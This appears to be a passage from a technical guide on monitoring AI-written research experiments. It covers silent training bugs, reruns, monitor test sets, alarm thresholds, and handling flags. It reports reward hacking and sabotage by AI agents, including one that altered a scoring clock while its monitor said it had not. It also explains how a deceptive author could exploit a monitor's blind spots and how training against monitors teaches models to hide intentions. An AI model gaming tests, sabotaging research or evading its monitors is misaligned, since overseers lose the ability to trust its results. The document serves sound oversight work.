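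An error in the training of BLOOM-176B, a large open language model, shows why a rule needs conditions on when it applies. The developers had split most layers across several graphics processors but kept full copies of some small layers on each one. A bug in DeepSpeed's optimizer limited the size of the gradients for these small layers on the first processor only, so the copies drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the error went undetected for 10 days. A suitable check would require copies of the same weights to stay equal, but only for the layers that the developers had copied.

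A rule like this gives a clearer signal than the loss, which varies from run to run even when nothing is wrong. Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training iteration. Existing methods caught only two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models automated tool detects silent errors in deep learning training* (2025). TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in training libraries, all of which developers confirmed. A monitor that reads only the experiment's own scripts is unlikely to catch such bugs.

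TrainCheck can't learn a rule that its example programs don't follow, and it may miss an error that those programs share. It also detects only violations of correct training procedure, so it won't flag a problem if the classifier trains correctly on leaked messages or the baseline trains correctly with poor settings.

### Reruns and second implementations

Rerunning an experiment with new seeds shows whether a gain could be luck. Suppose each method gets *n* runs, and the standard deviation between runs is *s* points for both. The standard error of the difference between their means is *s*√(2/*n*). For a difference of *d* points to equal two standard errors, each method needs

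*n* = 2 × (2*s*/*d*)² = 8*s*²/*d*² runs.

With a standard deviation of one point, a one-point difference therefore needs eight runs per method. The required number rises quickly as the difference gets smaller or the runs get noisier:

| Standard deviation per run | 0.5-point difference | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
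| 1 point | 32 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 4.8 points | 738 | 185 | 47 | 8 |

The last row uses the variation that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured on AIME 2024, the set of 30 competition problems. The run counts in the table are minimums. If the true difference is exactly two standard errors, the measured difference will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. To have an 80% chance of passing the usual 5% significance test, the group needs about twice as many runs, or 16 per method in the one-point example. Where the table lists a single run, the standard deviation must already be known, because one run is not enough to estimate it.

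The classifier's five baseline scores spanned 1.4 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, so the gain of 2.3 is about six standard errors, and more seeds would add little. All the runs also use the same test messages, so new seeds don't reduce the error from having only 1,000 of them. If the script leaks reworded test messages, every rerun will have the same leak.

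Reruns are more useful for checking whether the reported number came from the code. The group should run the submitted version in a clean environment with seeds of its own choice. This exposes placeholder results, hand-edited tables and scores from a lucky seed. For a large model, the group may only be able to run a smaller version of the experiment, but this can still be informative. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM error in a small language model, where merging the mismatched copies after 4,000 training steps changed the test loss by 4.7%. However, they already knew where to look, and a small rerun may not trigger errors that depend on scale.

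Some errors come from bugs in the software and persist until it changes. Li and colleagues studied 116 confirmed bugs that made PyTorch's compiler produce wrong outputs without a warning. Their testing tool found 23 more, 14 of which the developers marked as high priority. A group can rerun part of an experiment with the compiler switched off and compare the outputs, allowing for small rounding differences. Matching outputs don't rule out a bug in code that both runs use.

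An independent implementation can expose coding errors that reruns repeat. Its author should work from the specification without seeing the first version, because someone who reads it may copy its assumptions. A trusted model that can't write the whole experiment may still be able to write the data split or the metric. If its metric function gives 88% on predictions that the original scores at 90%, a person can compare the two short functions. But both implementations will be wrong if the specification asks for an unfair comparison.

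### Giving the results to the monitor

The group can include the results of these checks in the monitor's input. In *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026), hints from automated analysis tools raised the AUC of all six weak monitors tested, and recall at a 5% false alarm rate for five of them. But the computed list of changes in Kezendirane's study gave the 8B monitor more false alarms, so a group should test its monitor with and without such results.

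Each check's result should state what the check could not examine. If a leakage detector reports only "no leakage found", the monitor might skip the data code. Adding "could not determine what `reword` does" directs the monitor to the function that matters. Check failures should also go straight to a person, so that the monitor can't dismiss them.

The table below matches the flaws discussed so far with the checks most likely to block or expose them. The mechanical checks described here cannot settle whether the flaws in the last four rows are present, because that depends on what the data mean or what the experiment is supposed to show.

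| Flaw | Mechanical check | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics or features computed before the split | Withheld test data; static analysis | What unfamiliar functions do |
| Test items or their copies in the training set | Identifier comparison; flipped labels | Which original items are near-copies of each other |
| Settings or runs chosen by test score | Withheld test data, scored once | Whether earlier experiments already used the same test set |
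| Dropped or substituted data | Hashes and item counts | Whether the original data suit the question |
| Altered metric or denominator | Locked scoring | Whether the specified metric fits the claim |
| Lucky seed | Rerun with new seeds | Whether the remaining gain matters |
| Result with no experiment behind it | Trusted recomputation; rerun | Whether the experiment that did run is the right one |
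| Faulty model updates | One-batch checks; TrainCheck | Errors that break no known rule |
| Library or compiler bug | TrainCheck; rerun on different software | Which mismatches are only rounding |
| Weak baseline | Comparison of search sizes and published scores | Whether the settings were fair to both methods |
| Comparison that changes two things at once | None | Which difference caused the gain |
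| Column that gives away the answer | None | Whether the information would exist in real use |
| Split that ignores time or related items | None | Which items depend on each other |
| Benchmark that doesn't support the claim | None | What the result would show even if every number were right |

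## Measuring the monitor, setting its alarm threshold and acting on a flag

A monitor's measured recall and false alarm rate depend on which known experiments a group tests it on. The same test helps the group choose an alarm threshold, which matters because people will have time to check only some flagged experiments.

### Building the test set

A useful test set contains four kinds of experiment:

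| Kind | Example from the message classifier | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | A sound script, changed so that reworded test messages enter the training set | Flag |
| Natural flaw | An agent's own script that chose its settings on the test set | Flag |
| Sound experiment | A script that people have checked and rerun | Pass |
| Honest failure that looks suspicious | A bug crashed three of ten training runs, and the agent reported this and drew no conclusion | Pass |

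Honest failures that make a result misleading count as flaws, so the test set needs separate labels for the flaw and the motive.

Planted flaws are the easiest to collect in large numbers, and the tester knows where each one is. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might change a second decimal place, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. Each paper had one clean copy and three copies with up to four planted errors each.

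The twelve AI review systems in the study varied widely in how many errors they found. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of the errors with a detailed prompt and 63.9% with a one-sentence prompt. Two small models specially trained for reviewing, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, found less than 3%. Looking for any error in a whole paper is harder than answering narrow questions, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a small model can review at all. Because a test score applies only to one model with one prompt, the group should repeat the test if it changes either.

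Severity had a less regular effect. These are the average detection rates on the machine-learning papers, leaving out the two small models:

| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Mathematics | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

The systems found more of the subtle general errors than the clear ones, perhaps because the subtle ones included typos, which are easy to see and do little harm. A group testing a monitor should therefore record how visible a flaw is separately from how much it changes the result. For the classifier, the group could plant near-copies of 10, 190 or 800 test messages in the training set, which by the earlier estimates would add about 0.1, 2.3 and 9.5 points to the gain. It could use the smallest set to test whether the monitor can recognise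 a defect that is too small to matter.

After planting a flaw, the group should rerun the experiment so that the logs and results match the altered code. Otherwise the monitor may flag the script because of the mismatch, and this would be counted as finding the flaw. Making harmless edits of similar length in the sound scripts also helps, in case the monitor learns to recognise edited code.

### Natural flaws and cases that only look flawed

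Natural flaws are more realistic but much scarcer. In 2025, METR released MALT, a collection of 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. It contains 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, which METR found through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated screening, then confirmed by hand. Such a collection omits flaws that nobody noticed, so recall measured on it may overstate the monitor's true recall.

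METR found few natural examples of deliberate underperformance or sabotage, and no severe ones. It therefore instructed a model to behave this way and edited the model's reasoning to remove references to the instruction. This produced most of the 1,505 prompted records in MALT. METR warns that the behavior in these records is often obvious and may lack realism. Group members should report results on natural and artificial flaws separately, because a high score on artificial flaws can hide a low score on natural ones.

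The sound experiments need checking too. People reviewed 1,014 of the benign runs in MALT. The other 8,229 are only presumed benign, and METR estimates that 6% of them have the wrong label. If a group used these unreviewed runs as its sound cases, a perfect monitor could appear to have a 6% false alarm rate.

The clean papers in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues had a similar problem, since "clean" meant only that nobody had planted an error. The team's own review system, Skepthical, raised 99 flags on the 15 clean machine-learning papers, an average of 6.6 per paper. Its reported false-positive rate of 4.0% is the share of these flags that a panel of AI judges and automatic checks found clearly false. If any flag counted as an alarm, a large majority of the clean papers would probably have set one off. To plan its workload, a group needs to know the share of sound experiments that the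 monitor flags, which can be very different from the share of flags that are false.

Suspicious-looking honest work is the group that testers are most likely to leave out, and leaving it out flatters the monitor. Suppose 95% of a laboratory's sound experiments are tidy, while 5% have crashed runs, abandoned attempts or disappointing scores. The monitor flags 2% of the tidy ones and 40% of the messy ones, so its overall false alarm rate is

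0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%.

A test set with only tidy experiments would give a false-alarm rate of 2%, and people would face almost twice as many false alarms as they had planned for. A test set with equal numbers of tidy and messy experiments would give 21%. The group should therefore measure the rate separately for tidy and messy experiments and weight each by how common that kind of experiment is.

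Real monitors react to failure. Kezendirane's 8B monitor, for example, flagged honest failures more often than honest successes. METR's main results for MALT compare reward hacking only with entirely benign runs. They leave out runs with other labeled behaviour, such as giving up early, and METR describes the comparison that includes those runs as harder.

Rare cases also need oversampling. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a 100-item sample with two defects, drawn from a workload in which 2% of items are defective. A single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. If the monitor catches 14 of 20 flawed experiments, the 95% interval for recall still runs from 46% to 88%. Some labels will also be disputable, as the expert review of *Tampered ML* showed, so two people should judge the doubtful cases.

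### Flaws to hold back

The group will probably revise the monitor's prompt after seeing which flaws it misses. If the revisions focus on leakage and weak baselines, the monitor's score on new examples of those flaws shows how well it finds the kinds of flaws the group has already worked on. It may do much worse on a kind that the prompt never mentions.

Holding back individual examples isn't enough to reveal this, because a prompt that names leakage can help the monitor catch every leak, including the ones held back. The group should set aside whole types, such as altered denominators and unequal training, and test the monitor on them only when the prompt is final. If it then uses the results to improve the prompt, it needs new types for the next test.

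The material should also be new to the models. Zubeldia and colleagues chose papers that appeared after the training cutoff of every model in the study, so no model could have memorised the correct versions. They also froze Skepthical the day before the astrophysics papers were submitted.

### How the mix of cases changes a score

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, studied how a judge's performance depends on the other cases it sees. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 records of coding sessions, 268 of which contain reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records, and software engineers checked them. Models judged the records one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

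GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% on single records and 63% in groups. The paper calls this score a detection rate, but it is the average of two figures that each combine precision and recall, one for hacked records and one for benign ones, so it shouldn't be read as recall. With TRACE's mix of hacked and benign records, random guessing would score about 50% and a monitor that flagged nothing would score about 33%. A score of 45% can therefore come from a monitor that rarely flags anything. On single records, for example, everything Claude Opus 4.5 flagged was a hack, but it missed most of the hacks.

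Deshpande and colleagues also varied the share of benign records in each group from 25% to 90%. The models got better at identifying the kind of hack as this share rose, presumably because they had more normal behaviour to compare it with. Flaws may be even rarer in real experiments. If 2% of experiments are flawed, 82% of random groups of ten contain no flawed ones, a case these mixes did not cover. A team that shows its monitor several experiments at once should test it with a realistic mix of flawed and sound ones.

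When the monitor reads each experiment separately, its recall and false alarm rate don't depend on the share of experiments that are flawed, but its precision falls as that share shrinks.

### From the base rate to precision

Let *p* be the base rate (the share of experiments that are flawed), *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate. Out of *N* experiments, *Np* are flawed, and the monitor flags *Npr* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) are sound, and it flags *N*(1 − *p*)*f* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

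precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose 2% of 1,000 experiments are flawed, and the monitor has 78.3% recall and a 30% false alarm rate, the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash when given logs and code. It would flag about 16 of the 20 flawed experiments and 294 of the 980 sound ones, so only about 5% of its roughly 310 flags would be correct.

The next table compares this monitor with one that matches METR's best result for reward hacking, 87% recall at a 5% false alarm rate:

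| Share of experiments that are flawed | Precision with 78.3% recall, 30% false alarms | Precision with 87% recall, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 8% |
| 2% | 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 22% | 66% |
| 30% | 53% | 88% |
| 50% | 72% | 95% |

A test set in which half the cases are flawed would make even the first monitor look useful. When flaws are rare, precision is roughly *pr*/*f*, so halving the false alarm rate nearly doubles precision. Improving recall helps much less. If the first monitor caught all 20 flawed experiments, its precision would rise only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

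Low precision also makes people careless. Anthropic's engineers must approve some of the commands its coding agent proposes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described this check as weak, probably because almost none of the commands are malicious and the engineers stop expecting any to be.

### A threshold for 50 checks

Suppose people can check only 50 of the 1,000 experiments. If they picked 50 of the 310 flags at random, they would find two or three flawed experiments. They will do better by raising the threshold until only about 50 experiments exceed it:

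20*r* + 980*f* = 50.

The new threshold must cut false alarms from 30% of sound experiments to about 4%. The false alarm rate has to be 3.7% if recall at that threshold is 70%, but it can be 4.5% if recall is 30%.

The group has to read the remaining recall from its test results, because recall depends on how well the scores separate flawed experiments from sound ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores for both kinds of experiment follow bell curves of equal width. Recall then falls from 78.3% to about 35%. The 50 flags contain about 7 flawed experiments and 43 sound ones, and the other 13 flawed experiments go unflagged. For the same amount of work, people find nearly three times as many flaws as they would by checking flags at random.

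METR also chose its threshold by what its staff could handle, which it estimated was a false alarm rate of about 5%. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of deliberate underperformance. In the example above, the reward-hacking monitor would produce 66 flags, 17 of them correct, so even that monitor would need a slightly higher threshold.

Two problems with the scores limit how much a threshold can do. METR's monitors rarely used the middle of their 0-to-10 scale, which makes ties likely. If 120 experiments all score 10, no threshold will select just 50 of them, and the group needs another way to rank them, such as averaging several readings of each. Some flawed experiments also score so low that no usable threshold would catch them. In one run, an agent's code changed the clock that the scoring program used to time it. The monitor, o4-mini, gave this run a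 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

A single threshold may also not suit every type of flag. Zubeldia and colleagues found that 67% of the mathematical flags on clean machine-learning papers were clearly false, compared with 3% of the flags about general issues. A group that sees a similar difference can require a higher score for the less reliable type. It can also set a lower threshold for experiments that will inform a major decision, such as whether a safety method is ready to use.

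To measure a false alarm rate of 4% to within one percentage point, the group needs about 1,500 sound experiments. A smaller set is enough to choose a first threshold, which the group can adjust as real flags come in.

### Estimating how many experiments are flawed

Published figures give only a rough idea of the base rate. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini models in 17 simulated tasks that gave them an incentive for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of runs, which is one reason to use 2% in the example.

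The researchers designed the scenarios to tempt the models, so this isn't the rate at which ordinary experiments go wrong. The rate also depended heavily on the details. An accompanying post, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, reports rates of up to 8% when a more adversarial system ran the tests. In one scenario, where a budget spreadsheet contained a recommendation to replace the model, removing a sentence about deleting the model's weights lowered the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. Making the scenarios more realistic and removing the nudges tended to bring the rate close to zero.

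Another test also suggests that unprompted sabotage is rare. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues gave four Claude models opportunities to undermine safety research and found no unprompted sabotage.

Both studies looked for bad behaviour, but a review of experiments also has to catch honest errors, which are probably far more common. Yang and colleagues' detector flagged one such error, leakage, in 29.6% of public notebooks. So the share of misleading experiments at a laboratory could be well above 2%, even if none of its models commits sabotage.

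When flaws are rare, the number of flags doesn't give a reliable estimate of the base rate, because a tiny error in the false alarm rate *f* makes the estimate very inaccurate. If the monitor flags a share *q* of all experiments, then *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). With *q* at 31% and the rates in the example, this gives about 2%. If the true false alarm rate is 29% instead of 30%, it gives 4%.

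A random audit is more reliable. People thoroughly check experiments chosen at random, whatever their scores. If they find 2 flawed experiments among 100, the 95% interval for the base rate is 0.2% to 7%, which is wide but based on the laboratory's own work. The audit is also the only direct way to discover what the monitor misses in real use. With 50 checks available per batch, the group could use 40 on the highest-scoring experiments and 10 on a random sample of those that passed.

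### What repeated review adds

A monitor that misses most flaws can still catch at least one when a model plants several. Suppose a model has put one misleading flaw in each of five experiments, and the monitor catches each flaw with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all five is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so it catches at least one 83% of the time. Catching one gives people a reason to recheck the model's other experiments, where they may find the rest. Without that recheck, an average of 3.5 of the 5 flaws go undetected.

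False alarms add up in the same way. At a false alarm rate of 30%, five sound experiments also have an 83% chance of producing at least one flag. A flag is therefore no evidence against the author until a person confirms it.

The calculation depends on independence, and a blind spot can remove most of the benefit. In every row of this table, the monitor catches a given flaw with probability 0.3 on average:

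| Situation | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| Five flaws, caught independently | 83% |
| Five flaws of one type, with an even chance that the monitor can't recognise the type and otherwise a 60% chance of catching each | 49% |
| Five copies of one flaw, which the monitor always catches or always misses | 30% |
| One decisive flaw | 30% |

The last row is the most worrying for safety research. An experiment that decides whether a laboratory uses a safety method may happen only once, and catching the untrusted AI afterwards would be too late. A person should read the code for such an experiment whatever score the monitor gives it.

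Catches are probably more independent when the flaws are more varied. Zubeldia and colleagues found that whether a reviewer caught one planted error in a paper hardly predicted whether it caught the others. But they planted four different types of error, while an author with one bad habit may repeat the same mistake.

Using a second monitor doesn't guarantee independence either. On TRACE, the three best models gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time, about as often as repeated runs of a single model did (90.1%). That figure includes cases they all got right, so it doesn't directly measure shared misses. The systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested overlapped less. Pairs of them scored between 0.2 and 0.54 on the astrophysics papers, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical catches. A group can learn more by counting the flaws in its own test set that all its monitors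 miss than by measuring how often the monitors agree overall.

### From a flag to a decision

When the monitor flags an experiment, the group should first hold back the conclusion. The result can stay in the records, labeled "unconfirmed", but nobody should cite it, build on it or use it to justify a decision. Waiting does little harm if the flag turns out to be false, and it removes the pressure to finish the investigation quickly.

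A human reviewer then examines the evidence behind the flag. For the classifier, the reviewer reads the lines the monitor cited and checks whether copies of test messages can enter the training set. If the monitor's explanation is wrong, the reviewer should still look briefly at the surrounding code, because monitors sometimes flag a flawed experiment for the wrong reason. The reviewer can also ask the author model for its evidence, such as a list of which original message each copy came from, but should verify the answer against the data.

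Next, someone other than the untrusted model reruns the submitted code to confirm that it produces the reported number, then corrects the suspected flaw and runs it again. If the classifier's gain falls from 2.3 points to 0.3, the flaw made the result misleading, but if it falls only to 2.2, the conclusion stands even though the flaw is real. The group should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, so that nobody can adjust the standard to save a welcome result.

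If a rerun is too expensive, the experiment may stay unresolved, and its conclusion should then stay on hold. The group should record the outcome of each flag, because the share confirmed gives a running estimate of precision, and the confirmed flags supply naturally occurring flaws for the next test set.

After confirming a flaw, people should also review earlier experiments, starting with those by the same model and those that share the faulty code. Without this step, problems can go unnoticed for a long time. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes how an AI in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only through a large review of old records, prompted by events at OpenAI.

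### Telling error from intent

Once people have confirmed a flaw, their next step depends on whether it was deliberate. An honest error calls for a correction and perhaps a new question for the monitor. If the flaw was deliberate, everything else the untrusted model has produced becomes suspect.

The reviewer should first ask whether an ordinary mistake would explain the flaw. Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, as thezvi notes, so a wrong result alone doesn't establish misalignment. Better evidence would be reasoning in which the model planned the flaw, a false statement about what the code does, or several flaws that all favor the same conclusion. None of these is conclusive, since a confused model can also misreport its own work.

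The reviewer can also rerun the untrusted model on the same task under different conditions. If the model leaks test messages whether or not its instructions tell it to beat the baseline, it may misunderstand the method. If it leaks them only when told to beat the baseline, score-seeking is more likely. Google DeepMind's researchers used this approach when they removed the threat from the spreadsheet task. The approach takes many runs when the behaviour is rare, and a model that recognises it is being tested may act differently.

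Some cases will remain uncertain. Anthropic said in its February report that it had not evaluated how well its investigations of strange behaviour catch misaligned models, and that it expected them to catch blatant cases but perhaps not subtle ones. The group should therefore record "deliberate", "accidental" and "unknown" as separate findings, and check more of a model's work when the finding is "unknown".

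### How Anthropic reviews its own AI-written code

The same report describes the company's internal review at the beginning of 2026. People reviewed code before it entered the shared codebases, which held most of the important code for infrastructure and model development but only some research code. A Claude model also checked proposed changes for common errors, security problems and effects that differed from the change's stated purpose. This check mainly covered infrastructure and covered less experiment code, because researchers were less consistent about adding their code to the shared codebase.

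A separate monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.5, looked for misaligned actions by coding agents. It ran on at least a tenth of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, and raised about 10,000 flags a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week.

In Anthropic's test, the first stage caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, but Anthropic had not tested the filter. Since the filter decides which flags people may see, its misses matter as much as the first stage's. If it discarded half of the real attacks passed to it, the two stages together would catch only about 46%. Any group that uses a second model to filter flags should run the whole sequence on its test set and count what reaches a person.

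The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that by August, a monitor that read both prompts and outputs was examining 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. Some agent use had no coverage. A monitor's recall applies only to the work it reads, so one that catches 80% of the flaws in that work but reads only a quarter of the experiments catches 20% of flaws overall.

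### Keeping verdicts out of the author's training

Rewarding the author model for experiments that the monitor passes would also reward flaws that the monitor can't detect. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a finding by Baker and colleagues that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning taught it to hide its intentions.

Verdicts can also influence training indirectly. If a laboratory trains its next model only on experiments that passed review, the examples will still contain the flaws that the monitor missed. The laboratory should store verdicts separately from training data and check what the training system can read. A policy alone isn't enough. OpenAI had a policy against grading models' reasoning during training, but it accidentally did so for several models. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use that reasoning, but it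 couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

People can still tell the untrusted AI about a specific bug so that it can fix the experiment, but they should limit how many times it may resubmit. Suppose a monitor catches a flaw 78.3% of the time and gives an independent verdict on each submission. If the flaw remains, the chance that at least one of five submissions passes is 1 − 0.783⁵, or about 71%. After a confirmed flag, a person should approve the corrected version, and the earlier verdicts should stay attached to it.

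### When the author chooses the flaw

A test on planted errors measures the monitor's average performance on flaws that the testers chose. An author trying to deceive the group may instead choose the flaws that the monitor is worst at catching. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the flaws in each of nine types and none in a tenth. Its average recall across the ten types is 81%, but it would catch nothing from an author that used only the tenth type.

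A monitor's measured accuracy may also not carry over from one untrusted model to another. Khursheed and colleagues found that monitors caught a smaller share of the reward hacking by models trained to follow a set of written principles than by the original model. METR warns that its monitors' measured accuracy on MALT may be too high if models can learn to conceal their intentions better.

The group should therefore publish recall for each type of flaw and each author model, along with the average. The monitor needs help from a person or a mechanical check where recall is lowest. Even the lowest recall isn't a lower bound for a deceptive author, who could use a flaw that the group never thought to test.
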